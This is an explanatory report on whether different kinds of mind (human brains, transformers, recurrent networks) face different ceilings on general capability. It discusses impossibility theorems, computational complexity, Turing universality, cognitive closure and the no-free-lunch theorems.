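# Do different kinds of minds face different ceilings on general capability?

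## What is a capability ceiling, and what counts as a different kind of mind?

A capability ceiling is an upper limit on what a system can do. Researchers and philosophers have proposed such limits for human brains, for computers in general and for particular designs of artificial neural network. Some of the proposals rest on theorems in logic and computer science, and others on measurements of how AI systems improve as developers make them larger. If AI systems face a ceiling close to human ability, their progress will level off there, but if the ceiling is much higher, they could go far beyond people. The question would then be how quickly that transition, known as takeoff, would happen.

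Much of the disagreement comes from the word "limit", which covers several different claims. A single piece of arithmetic is enough to separate them.

### Three things people mean by a limit

Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, describes the method taught in schools, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For two 20-digit numbers, this takes 400 small products, followed by a long addition with carries. Most adults could do it on paper in about a quarter of an hour, with some risk of a mistake. Hardly anyone can do it in their head, though Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century German mental calculator, did it in six minutes. An ordinary computer chip stores each number in two 64-bit words, does four built-in multiplications, adds the results and finishes within a few billionths of a second.

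An *absolute ceiling* is a limit that no amount of time, memory, data or energy would lift. Multiplication has no such ceiling, but some other tasks do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the known impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind them, and two of its groups are absolute. One contains results such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. The other covers cases where the information a task needs has been lost. For example, someone who learns only the last digit of a product cannot work out which two numbers were multiplied, no matter how long they think or what kind of mind they have.

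A *resource-bound ceiling* is the best a system can do with fixed resources. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify such limits as intractability, where there is too little memory or computing power to reach a solution. Dase's recorded feats show him approaching such a ceiling. The table gives Dase's times divided by the number of digit products the school method would need.

| Length of each number | Digit products | Dase's time | Seconds per digit product |
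|---|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 64 | 54 seconds | 0.8 |
| 20 digits | 400 | 6 minutes | 0.9 |
| 40 digits | 1,600 | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| 100 digits | 10,000 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 3.2 |

The last column nearly quadruples, but it would stay level if multiplying digits were the only work involved. This suggests that keeping hundreds of intermediate figures in mind became harder as the numbers grew. However, these are one man's exhibition pieces, and Dase may have used other shortcuts. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss remarked that a person skilled at calculation could have done the 100-digit problem with pencil and paper in about half the time. Paper raises the ceiling by adding memory, without changing a person's understanding of multiplication.

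The remaining claim is that two systems differ *only in speed or in the resources they use*. A chip and a person with paper arrive at the same product, though the chip is roughly a hundred billion times faster than Dase was. Neither has a ceiling here that the other lacks. With a one-second deadline, however, the chip can still multiply 20-digit numbers while most people would struggle with two-digit ones, so the difference in speed becomes a difference in what each can do. A claim about a ceiling therefore has little content unless it includes the resources allowed.

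A recent public dispute arose from this omission. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Its example is chess, which Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. The paper also reports the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The two positions are compatible. Hassabis and Musk were denying an absolute ceiling, on the grounds that the brain is like a universal machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. The paper doubts that brains clearly qualify, but it mainly argues that people face a resource-bound ceiling, because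 with finite memory, time and attention they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

### Kinds of mind

In this report, a kind of mind is a class of systems, conscious or not, that share an architecture, a way of learning and a physical substrate. Architecture means how the parts connect and how information moves between them.

A human *brain* has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. The neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Their connections form loops, and the brain learns throughout life by changing the strength of those connections. It can hold only a handful of new items in conscious attention at once, which is why people like Dase are rare.

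A *transformer* is the type of network behind most of today's large language models. It breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on all the earlier ones. Developers train the network to predict the next token better by adjusting its parameters, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed once people are using it. A transformer can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and read it back before it answers, much as a person uses paper to work through a problem.

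A *recurrent network* processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of work however long the text has become, whereas a transformer's attention does more work per token as the text grows. But everything the network will need later has to fit in the state.

A *hybrid* stacks both recurrent and attention layers. The recurrent layers keep a running summary, which takes little compute, and a few attention layers can look back for an exact detail, such as the seventh digit of the first number.

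Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids usually run on the same chips and learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error. They differ mainly in architecture. A brain also differs from them in substrate and in how it learns, so a difference found between two artificial networks may not carry over to a comparison with people.

How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a transformer with standard training, which failed at multi-digit multiplication, to one that succeeded after a different kind of training. The second transformer's training examples spelled out the intermediate steps at first, then gradually dropped them, which forced the network to carry out the steps internally. Multiplication is difficult because it requires combining information from distant digits.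 A digit in the middle of a 40-digit product, for example, depends on about 20 pairs of digits scattered across both numbers and on carries from every column to its right. Only the successful network had learned these long-range links.

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), a 12-layer transformer with suitable training data multiplied two 15-digit numbers without written working, at a time when the far larger GPT-4 often struggled with long multiplications. One trained transformer's failure is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on transformers, since the right parameter settings may exist even if training didn't find them.

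### Inductive bias

One course of training can find the right settings while another misses them, because many rules can fit the same data. Suppose a learner has seen ten thousand correct products of short numbers. The school method of multiplication fits all of them, but so does a memorised list of the ten thousand answers combined with guesses for everything else, and so do countless rules in between. Whatever leads the learner to one of these rules rather than another is its *inductive bias*.

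The bias can come from the architecture, the order of the examples or the training objective. For example, a recurrent network that must compress the past into a small state leans towards rules that need little memory. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* also describes a model that reached perfect accuracy with no written-out steps to learn from, after the researchers built in a bias towards the long-range links between digits. In brains, evolution supplied much of the bias. Every learner needs a bias, because finite experience always fits many generalisations, but one that helps with one family of problems may hurt with another. Different kinds of mind could therefore have different strengths even with equal time, memory and data.

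### Easy problems, hard problems and hard cases

Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed grow with the size of the input. Three of their classes recur in arguments about ceilings. (Strictly they contain yes-or-no questions, but most tasks can be rephrased that way.)

**P** is the set of problems that can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Multiplication is one example. The school method takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications for two *n*-digit numbers, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

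**NP** contains the problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to verify. Similarly, finding two factors of a large number may take an enormous search, while checking a suggested pair takes a single multiplication.

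**PSPACE** contains the problems that a method can solve with a modest amount of memory, which it can erase and reuse, and any amount of time. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game with a large board and a cap on the number of moves. PSPACE includes every problem in NP, which in turn includes every problem in P. A method can solve any NP problem in modest memory by trying the candidate solutions one at a time and erasing each failure before starting the next.

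As of late November 2026, no one had proved whether P and NP are different, though most computer scientists believe they are. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that they differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), after AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

These classes describe how the work grows as inputs get larger, which can be a poor guide to inputs of practical size, as recent work on 3-SAT shows. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) explains for general readers, held that the worst-case time must grow exponentially. Anthropic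 refuted it in October 2026 with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI reached a similar result independently. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that OpenAI's method is the same as trying every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so OpenAI's algorithm does not raise any practical ceiling.

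Mathematicians also long took the school method of multiplication to be the fastest possible, until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960, as Murtagh recounts. Later methods use the fast Fourier transform, which recasts the digits so that the numbers can be multiplied position by position, and reduce the work for *n*-digit numbers to little more than *n* log *n*. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model got below even that. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) calls such algorithms "galactic", because their fixed overheads are so large that they bring no gain at practical sizes. Since the best known method may still be improved on, establishing a ceiling requires a proof that no method can do better. Such proofs have begun to appear. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported one from OpenAI for multiplying square tables of numbers, which shows that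 for tables of *n* rows the work must grow roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, whoever or whatever does it.

A problem's worst case can also be harder than its typical case. A proof of *worst-case hardness* shows that some instances of a problem defeat every efficient method, but not how common those instances are. For example, nearly three quarters of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so you can usually find a factor of a 600-digit number just by checking its digits. The hard case is a product of two large primes. Cryptographers choose such products on purpose, because a code that was only occasionally hard to break would be useless. The problems a mind meets in ordinary life are neither uniformly random nor picked by an adversary, and a worst-case theorem alone gives no information about how hard they are.

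### General capability

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but people don't consider it more capable than a person. *General capability* therefore has to mean something like breadth, or how well a system does across many tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. The simplest measure is a weighted average of the system's scores on each task, where each score runs from 0 to 1.

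*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure of this sort from a standard theory of human cognitive abilities. It has ten components, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10% of the score. A well-educated adult's performance defines 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten components, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

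In most comparisons between different kinds of mind, each will be better at something, so which one scores higher overall will depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a calculator scores 1 on arithmetic and 0 on understanding letters from customers, while a clerk scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the clerk wins, 0.55 to 0.5. The calculator wins once arithmetic counts for more than about 53% of the total. At 60%, it wins 0.6 to 0.48.

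The overall result also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a measure that penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give it zero, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at zero for storing new long-term memories. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues against equal weights. It proposes giving more weight to abilities that are more central to human cognition, and reporting how much the result changes when the weights change. The reporting seems more useful here, since nobody has an agreed way of measuring centrality in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party making a claim about general intelligence usually picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set afterwards.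 Reporting how the result changes also guards against this abuse.

Rankings may reverse less often in practice than the arithmetic allows. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) weights abilities by their importance to different work activities and finds that the ranking of AI systems changes very little from one activity to the next. This may not hold for more varied tasks or minds, because office activities draw on overlapping skills and current AI systems are far more like one another than like a brain.

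How capable humans appear also depends on which tasks are counted. If every computable problem had equal weight, people and all existing machines would score close to zero, with almost no difference between them. This report therefore considers the tasks people care about, where the difference is large enough to matter.

A limit matters to the question of different ceilings only if it restricts some kinds of mind more than others on important tasks, or if it restricts every kind of mind at a level not far above the human one. Small working memory, for example, restricts an unaided brain but not a chip. Some formal limits give no reason to expect machines to stall where people do. Turing's theorem applies equally to transformers, recurrent networks and brains, unless human thought somehow escapes it, as a few philosophers and physicists have argued. The bound on matrix multiplication also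 applies to every kind of mind, and it is nowhere near human performance.

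## Can every general-purpose mind do what any other can, given enough time and memory?

Turing's 1936 paper, which showed that some problems defeat every program, also contains the best reason to think that all general-purpose minds share one absolute ceiling. In it, Turing described a universal machine. Later writers have used the idea to argue that people, computers and any other sufficiently flexible minds can all do the same things in the end. Their argument has four premises:

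1. One machine can imitate every other machine that works by following rules.
2. A person with pen and paper can do what that machine does.
3. A computer can do it too.
4. Anything a mind does, some rule-following machine could also do.

If all four are true, these minds differ only in speed and memory.

### Rules, paper and physics

Turing modelled his machines on people who calculated by rote. In the 1930s, businesses and governments employed thousands of these clerks, known as "computers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the conditions that a rote method must meet. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and reach the right result in a finite number of steps. A person must also be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. Turing argued that a simple machine that reads and writes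 symbols on a tape can carry out every such method. A clerk with enough time can also do whatever the machine does, because the machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions.

An adding machine has its rules built in, and so does a machine that sorts names. The universal machine's only built-in rules are for reading and carrying out instructions. The instructions for adding or sorting are on its tape, next to the data. Almost every modern computer works this way, which is why one phone can both play chess and translate Greek.

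Neither a phone nor a clerk is strictly universal, because no physical system has unlimited memory, but more memory is all either would need. A transformer is more limited unless it writes a chain of thought.

A clerk may have no realistic hope of finishing a task that is possible in principle. For example, a clerk can check whether a logical formula is true in every possible case by drawing up a table with one row for each combination of true and false. A formula with 50 variables needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ rows, which would take 36 million years at one row a second. A chip that handles a billion rows a second finishes in 13 days. The clerk would also have to avoid mistakes, since an error rate of one row in a million would produce about a billion errors.

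The argument so far covers only rote work, but minds also invent theories and fall in love. The physicist David Deutsch used the laws of physics to include those activities. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains his principle that a universal machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so some program should be able to reproduce whatever it does. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concludes that artificial general intelligence must be possible, although nobody yet knows how brains do what they do. The argument fails if human thought depends on something that no computer can simulate.

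Deutsch's principle also sets no limit on how much time or memory the simulation would take. Some physical systems seem to take an ordinary computer astronomically long to simulate, which is one reason quantum computing, the field Deutsch founded, exists.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the chess player

Hassabis used this argument in a dispute over whether human intelligence is general, which began in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun considers human intelligence highly specialised and its generality an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some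 degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he judged generality by what an architecture could learn with enough time, memory and data, and he counted both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

LeCun answered in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They think Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people have neither. An educated adult can do many things but can't play chess like a grandmaster, and people can't become good at just anything by specialising. Carlsen illustrates the second point, because he seems brilliant only in comparison with other people.

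According to The Decoder, LeCun also says that people play chess so badly because brains lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible continuations. If he is right, the chess example shows a ceiling set by limited resources. Suppose a strong program needs ten billion elementary steps to choose a move, which takes one processor a few seconds. A person who carried out the same steps by hand, one per second and without a break or an error, would play the same moves but take 317 years over each one.

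Hassabis agreed that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move. He was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good objection to the paper's claim that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. People did not evolve to design airliners, so either that range is very wide or people can go beyond it. One possible reply is that engineering reuses old skills such as language, toolmaking and spatial reasoning. Even so, those few skills have let people do a very wide range of things, and chess alone is a poor guide to how wide.

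### Counting what a memory can hold

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue more generally that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They don't calculate the fraction, but the calculation takes only a few lines.

Some tasks take a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones) as input and have a yes-or-no answer. Each such task is a function that assigns an answer to every possible string. There are 2ⁿ strings, and the answer for each can be chosen independently, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. With two bits, there are four strings (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 functions, including "both bits are 1" and "the bits differ".

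Suppose that everything a system has to work with, including its program, fits into *M* bits of memory. The memory can be in 2^*M* different states, and each state fixes at most one function, so the system can pick out at most 2^*M* functions. To be able to pick out every possible function, it needs at least 2ⁿ bits, one for each possible input, which is as much memory as the whole list of answers would take up.

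| Bits in the input | Possible inputs, and bits of memory needed to cover every function | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 50 | about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | a number with about 340 trillion digits |

A memory of 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, is within the wide range of estimates for the human brain. Covering every function of 50-bit inputs would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ more bits. Each missing bit halves the share of functions the memory can cover, so it can cover at most one in N, where N is a number with about 38 trillion digits. A 50-bit input is very small, equivalent to a picture made of five rows of ten black or white squares.

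The same calculation applies to neurons, chips and anything else that stores information. Extra memory hardly helps, because a system with a thousand times as much could cover all 59-bit inputs instead of all 49-bit ones. Covering all 270-bit inputs would take more bits of memory than there are atoms in the observable universe.

This is still not an absolute ceiling. Every one of these functions is computable, because a machine with enough memory could look up the answer in a list. Hassabis's claim about what a system could learn in theory therefore still holds, but for most of these functions "enough data" would mean nearly every case, because the answer for one input gives no information about the answer for any other. The no-free-lunch theorems build on a similar observation.

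### Do the missing functions matter?

Most of the functions that no memory can cover are useless. They have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, so nobody could even say what the task was. The tasks people set themselves have much shorter descriptions. For example, it takes only a sentence or two to specify the task of deciding whether a 50-bit number is prime, or whether the black squares in a picture form a connected shape. According to a blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab, any function a computer can work out efficiently must also have a compositional structure, meaning that it can be built up from simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A learner biased towards such structure can ignore nearly all functions and lose little of practical value.

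Goldfeder and colleagues also deliberately exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks from their own proposed goal for AI research, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. An AI that met this goal would learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and would learn useful tasks that people can't do. But if useless tasks don't count against an AI, they shouldn't count against people either, and the counting argument then provides very little evidence that human intelligence is narrow.

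Some useful tasks do remain out of a person's reach. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so chess isn't one of the patternless functions, but working out that move takes too long. Looking up a number in a telephone directory for the whole world takes no thought, but the entries follow no useful pattern, so a person would have to memorise them. Ten digits for each of eight billion people come to about 33 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card and is far below 125 terabytes, so a brain might have room for them. But at ten seconds per number, memorising them all would take about 2,500 years. People are limited by how fast they can learn long before they run out of storage.

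Some useful tasks may also have short descriptions that no human could ever find or understand. We can't find out by counting functions whether such tasks exist, because the difficulty would lie in the concepts they require.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. His main example, from 1989, is the link between the brain and consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about their neurons by studying the brain, but neither method gives access to both. McGinn concludes that human beings can't form the concept that would connect the two. On his view, the link is still a natural one, and a differently built mind might understand it easily.

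The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which are beyond human cognition. He argues that the mind is a biological organ, and that the same built-in structure makes some things easy to learn and puts others out of reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. More time or memory wouldn't help if it can't form the concept of a prime. If people have similar gaps, different kinds of minds have different absolute ceilings, and the universality argument fails to rule out those differences.

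David Deutsch rejects the idea that other minds could have abilities people can't acquire. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI systems should be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. As part of his answer, Deutsch replied to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand things that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Rees's idea requires the extraterrestrials to have special hardware for those concepts. Deutsch said any such hardware would have to be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals. He argued that an artificial device could calculate the same signals and send them to a human brain, giving the person the missing ability.

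This answer relies on changing the brain, so it doesn't show that an unmodified person could grasp the concept. Deutsch makes a similar concession about apes when he guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, an ape's hardware is as universal as ours, yet no ape understands quantum mechanics. If universal hardware and cognitive closure can coexist in apes, they could also coexist in us.

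Deutsch needs a stronger claim to exclude that possibility, and he defends one in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, the ability to create explanations doesn't come in degrees, and any mind that has it can in principle reach every explanation. People still differ in what they understand, but Deutsch attributes most of this to culture, interest and prior knowledge. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, they could learn quantum computing, though some might first have to learn much of the culture around it. He compared this to how his own relatives learned new languages after being forced to migrate.

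Computational universality doesn't establish this stronger claim. Suppose an extraterrestrial physicist's mind were written as a program and a human clerk ran it by hand. The clerk would eventually write down the physicist's predictions, and perhaps its explanations, without understanding any of them, because following a rote method neither requires insight nor provides it. The clerk could try to learn the physics from the program's output, but would succeed only if the explanation could be broken into steps a human can understand.

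The history of science gives some support to the idea that explanations can be broken down in this way. Nobody can picture a space with a thousand dimensions, but students learn to calculate in one by extending the rules for two and three. Quantum mechanics defies everyday intuition, and thousands of people learn it every year. But this record includes only the concepts that people managed to form. Goldfeder and colleagues argue similarly that people feel their abilities are general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. This problem weakens Deutsch's evidence, but it also leaves defenders of closure unable to produce a confirmed example. A question that seems hopeless may only need a better idea, and this could be true even of consciousness.

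An explanation can also be too long for a person to finish, even if every step is easy. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about six billion words in 70 years. No unaided person could understand a theory that required reading more than that. Large language models train on trillions of words, so their limit on this kind of learning is much higher, whether or not any concept is impossible for people to understand in principle.

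### Differences in speed and memory

If the four premises are true, any general-purpose mind could carry out any task that another can, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. Universality alone doesn't determine how much time or memory that would take, so people's resource-bound ceiling could be close to the best possible or many orders of magnitude below it.

Deutsch accepts that speed matters. He told Patel that, within the age of the universe, people couldn't solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. But he thinks people could always catch up with a faster mind by using the technology that made it fast. Patel doubted that human memory and speed could be expanded so easily. Computers give people access to far more memory and calculation, but people can take in the results only as fast as they can read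 and think. An upgrade that also replaced those slow steps would remove the bottleneck, but it would turn the person into a different kind of mind and leave the ceiling of an ordinary human brain unchanged.

Two universal systems can each imitate the other, but imitation may take far more resources in one direction than in the other. A person imitating a computer has to apply rules consciously, which brains do badly, at a rate of perhaps one step per second. The same brain can recognise a friend's face in under half a second because it has specialised circuits for that. A computer imitating a brain has to simulate an enormous number of connections, but it can carry out billions of steps per second, and engineers can add more chips. It is therefore likely to be far more practical for a computer to imitate a brain than for a person to imitate a computer.

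Even if Deutsch is right that no AI will be fundamentally more intelligent than people, AI could still far outperform them. A system that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do a century of thinking in 53 minutes.

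## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general mind?

The no-free-lunch theorems are results about learning and search. The best-known ones show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite them as a reason no AI can be truly general, and the AI researcher François Chollet has used them to argue against an intelligence explosion. The theorems cover every method of learning, so if they ruled out a general machine, they would also rule out a general brain.

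### The two original theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for learning. It concerns an unknown function *f* that gives each of a finite set of inputs one of a finite set of labels. The learner sees the correct labels for some inputs, called the training set *d*, and guesses the rest. Only the inputs outside the training set count, so memorising earns no credit. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists two further conditions: the labels contain no random errors, and the learner's score is its share of wrong guesses. If every possible *f* is equally likely, then for any training set and any two learning algorithms A and B,

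E(error | *d*, A) = E(error | *d*, B),

where E stands for the expected value. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, work out what this shared error is. With *k* possible labels it is (*k* − 1)/*k*, or half the guesses with two labels and nine tenths with ten. Random guessing does just as well.

Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search in 1997. Here *f* gives each candidate solution a value, such as the cost of each possible design for a bridge. A search algorithm examines one new candidate at a time and can use the values it has seen to choose the next. After *m* candidates, a performance measure Φ scores the values found, for example by the lowest cost among them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states that the expected performance E(Φ | *f*, *m*, A), summed over all possible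 functions *f*, is the same for every algorithm A. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always moves towards higher costs is therefore as good at finding a cheap bridge as one that moves towards lower costs.

### A proof with three unseen points

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 8 and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner has seen that 1, 3 and 5 have the label 1, while 2 and 4 have the label 0. It now has to label 6, 7 and 8. There are eight ways to label them, and all eight fit the training set. The table shows how many correct answers three learners would get in each case.

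| True labels of 6, 7, 8 | Continues the pattern (guesses 0, 1, 0) | Reverses the pattern (guesses 1, 0, 1) | Always guesses 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Every learner averages 1.5 points across the eight labellings. Whatever it guesses for the number 6, the guess is right in four labellings and wrong in four, and the same is true of 7 and 8, so each guess scores half a point on average. Studying the training set more cleverly can't help, because the training set is the same in all eight cases.

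The proof for search is similar. If every function is equally likely, the values seen so far give no information about the remaining candidates, so it makes no difference which one the algorithm examines next.

### The uniform average

The no-free-lunch theorems depend on the premise that every function is equally likely. This amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each label, in which case the past is no guide to the future and nothing, including a brain, could learn. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

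The result changes when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose the odd-even pattern continues 90% of the time, and the other seven labellings share the remaining 10% equally. The learner that continues the pattern now averages 2.83 correct answers out of 3, the one that always guesses 0 averages 1.94, and the one that reverses the pattern averages 0.17.

Wolpert never claimed that the uniform average describes the real world, and calls it a tool for proving things about other distributions. More generally, an algorithm's expected performance is its score on each function multiplied by that function's probability, summed over all functions. An algorithm therefore does well if it suits the problems that are likely to occur. An uneven distribution doesn't guarantee this, because it may favour a different algorithm. If the labelling 1, 0, 1 had the 90% share, for example, reversing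 the pattern would be the best of the three strategies.

Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, a standard technique in which researchers hold back some of their data, test several algorithms on it and choose the best performer. "Anti-cross-validation" would choose the worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the two methods do equally well. No scientist would use the second, but preferring the first involves an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state mathematically.

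Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the theorem also applies to learning from experience which kinds of problem are common. In one of their examples, each creature in an enormous population is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number unchanged survive. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the numbers 4, 8 and 11 will survive a new number, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can strengthen a useful bias only if the first population already had one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it did, because simple molecular machinery arises by chance more often than complicated machinery.

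This is a modern form of David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of how experience can justify any prediction. It is a serious philosophical problem, but it affects people and transformers equally, so it gives no reason to expect one to stall before the other.

### Compressible data

Real problems differ measurably from coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the data. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

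Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested real datasets by using trained neural networks to compress the correct labels. They counted the size of the network as part of the compressed file, so that a network couldn't succeed just by storing the answers. The labels compressed well for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of photographs. Random labels would have a minuscule chance of compressing this well. These results may not hold for everything in nature, because people usually publish datasets they expect to contain a pattern. But people choose the tasks they care about in much the same way, so the results may still hold for those tasks.

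The researchers also found that very different problems have some structure in common. They rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements as images and gave them to convolutional networks, which were built for computer vision. These networks are biased towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, which mean nothing in a table. They still learned to predict the labels, and they could be compressed enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases. Even before training, language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to come with the architecture, and it is useful for many unrelated tasks. This helps to explain why transformers have taken over work that used to need separate systems for images, speech and text.

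A general learner can also contain several specialised ones and test which of them suits the problem. Choosing among them this way causes little overfitting. Under a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, if the best of 1,000 models is picked by its accuracy on 20,000 held-out examples, that score overstates its true accuracy by at most about 1.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a million models, the limit is about 2.1 points. Wolpert objects that bounds like this treat the true function as fixed and average over the data, although the learner knows the data and not the function. The bounds therefore can't prove that one algorithm will do better than another on unseen inputs without some assumption about which functions are likely, but Goldblum and colleagues give evidence for such an assumption.

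### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to turn the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain it for non-specialists in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* and argue that it essentially solves the problem of induction. The method takes every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), so a program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

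If some program of *L* bits predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about *L* bits, however long the data continue. A predictor's loss is one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, and zero when it was certain of that outcome. For a 10,000-bit program and a billion predictions, the average extra loss is at most about 0.00001 bits per prediction.

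Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner gets a free lunch if simple functions are more likely in this sense. Their first result, which they call "extremely weak", guarantees only that some algorithm does slightly better than chance. They got better results from an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training set, but only with suitable training examples. In one case, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label is the string's first digit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest explanation is that every label is 0, and the algorithm gets the other eight wrong. It would probably have found the right rule from a random selection of strings.

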